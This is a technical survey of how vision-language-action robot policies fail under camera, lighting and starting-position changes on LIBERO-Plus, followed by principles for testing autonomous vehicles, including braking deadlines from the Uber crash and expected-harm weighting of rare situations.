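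Applying two changes together lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by more than their separate effects predicted. Abbas and Deny's rule of multiplying success rates would therefore have overestimated this policy's success.

Newer policies are better but have the same weak points. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six on LIBERO-Plus, three of them closely enough to the official procedure for strict comparison:

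| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Robot start | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 96.8% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 94.9% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 44.7% | 72.0% | 94.2% |

The three policies perform almost equally on unchanged tasks, but GR00T-N1.7 completes about half as many tasks as π0.5 when the robot arm starts in a different position. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested ABot-M0, whose success rate fell from 96.75% on LIBERO to 80.03% across all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, with no single change causing the whole drop.

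### Looking or replaying

A policy could succeed on LIBERO by recognising the scene and repeating a motion from training. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, a policy still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the policy grasped the soup. OpenVLA and π0 failed once an object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and π0.5 failed at about 0.4.

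Fei and colleagues similarly found that extra objects barely affected five of their ten policies, but success fell sharply when the target object was moved. When they replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero, so the policies were not simply replaying one motion regardless of input. With only the room camera blacked out, three policies still completed 43% to 67% of tasks using the wrist camera.

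Black frames are unlike anything in training, though, and could disrupt even a policy that normally ignores most of the picture. A better test would repeat the first image for the rest of the task. A policy that still completed the task would have used vision to choose a motion but not to guide it. The evidence so far is consistent with several of the 2025 policies working this way, at least on tasks close to their training.

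### Repairs to robot policies

Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changes to the robot's starting state. The same automated pipeline produced the training runs and the benchmark, so the camera gain may not extend to other kinds of camera change.

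The two results may differ because the correct motion stays the same when the camera moves but changes when the starting position does. A policy could therefore improve on moved cameras by learning to ignore the viewpoint. It could also pass the camera test by relying on the wrist camera, which doesn't move when the room camera does. For this reason, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) hides the wrist camera's images in both training and testing.

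Other fixes have done well on one of the two problems. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that a policy with four camera views completed 95.70% of LIBERO tasks from familiar camera positions and 95.15% from unfamiliar ones, though it tested different camera changes from those in LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% under changes to the robot's starting state but acknowledges that its method alone does not solve viewpoint changes.

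*Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) corrects the input instead. Its system, WACO, handles small shifts of the camera or the robot's base, such as a bumped tripod. It is hard to tell which of the two moved. Suppose the camera, the base and a mug lie along a line at positions c, b and m. The robot's joint angles and a depth image of its arm together give c − b. If that distance grows by 5 cm, either the camera moved forward or the base moved back. The mug's distance from the base, m − b, is unchanged if the camera moved, but if the base moved, it is 5 cm greater and the arm must reach farther.

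WACO settles this by comparing the table and background with an earlier picture of the empty workspace, which shows how far the camera moved. It then warps the image to the original viewpoint and converts the arm's position and movements to the original base position. The policy also trains on images with the flaws that warping introduces. The success rate on shifted setups rose by 13.2 percentage points in simulation and 36.7 on a real robot, closing 90% and 87% of the gap, respectively, to a version given the true positions.

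Larger camera movements bring problems that no correction of this kind can solve. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) shows a robot working with a hand-held camera and attributes its remaining failures mainly to objects at the edge of the picture, movements beyond the arm's reach, and parts of the scene hidden from view.

### What a test for use has to add

For a vehicle, a test should score whole encounters and measure whether a correct prediction arrives in time. Let the car's speed be v, its maximum braking a and the fastest rate at which braking can build up j. To stop before reaching the obstacle, it must start braking at least

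v / 2a + a / 2j

seconds before impact, to a close approximation. Uber's software limited a to 7 m/s² and j to 5 m/s³. At 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, the two terms are 1.4 and 0.7, so the deadline was about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software first predicted that the woman would be fully in the car's path at 1.2 seconds, 0.9 seconds too late, although it had detected her 4.4 seconds earlier. The time between detection and a usable prediction is invisible in a test that scores each image separately.

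A team can evaluate a vision system's labels and predictions on recorded drives, but only up to the point where the car would have responded differently from the one in the recording. If it would have braked when the recorded car did not, the rest of the recording no longer shows what its cameras would see, so testing the response requires a simulator or a closed track.

Rare situations need weights. If situation s occurs f_s times over some distance, the whole system fails in a share p_s of cases, and each failure causes harm h_s, the expected harm is

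H = Σ_s f_s p_s h_s

Here is an invented comparison:

| Situation | Encounters | Harm per failure | System A fails | System B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicle | 10,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Person pushing a bicycle across the road | 10 | 1,000 | 20% | 5% |

System A has fewer expected failures than System B (12 versus 20.5) but higher expected harm (2,010 versus 520). The harm values are judgements, so the tester should also publish the failure rate for each situation.

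Ordinary driving provides too few rare encounters to estimate those rates. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 staged encounters without a failure. The trials should vary the person, the bicycle, the speed and the lighting, because 300 repetitions of one scene would not be independent. Another reason to test rare cases deliberately is that cars running the same software can repeat the same error for as long as the situation lasts, as Waymo's second collision shows.

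The test should also include objects that the system can't recognise, and score how it responds. The NTSB reports that after the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes, and to brake hard even when that can only reduce the severity of an impact. The tester should count unnecessary stops as well as collisions, because a car that braked for every unknown object would cause other problems. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

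A robot arm's success rate alone doesn't distinguish a harmless pause from a smashed glass. The scene with the missing salad dressing could test for this difference, with full marks for stopping and reporting that the bottle isn't there. WACO rejects its estimate if it implies that the base has tilted by more than 2 degrees or left the floor by more than 2 cm, and this check could trigger a stop. Li and colleagues instead let the policy continue uncorrected, which is reasonable for measuring success in a simulator but could send a real arm to the wrong place.
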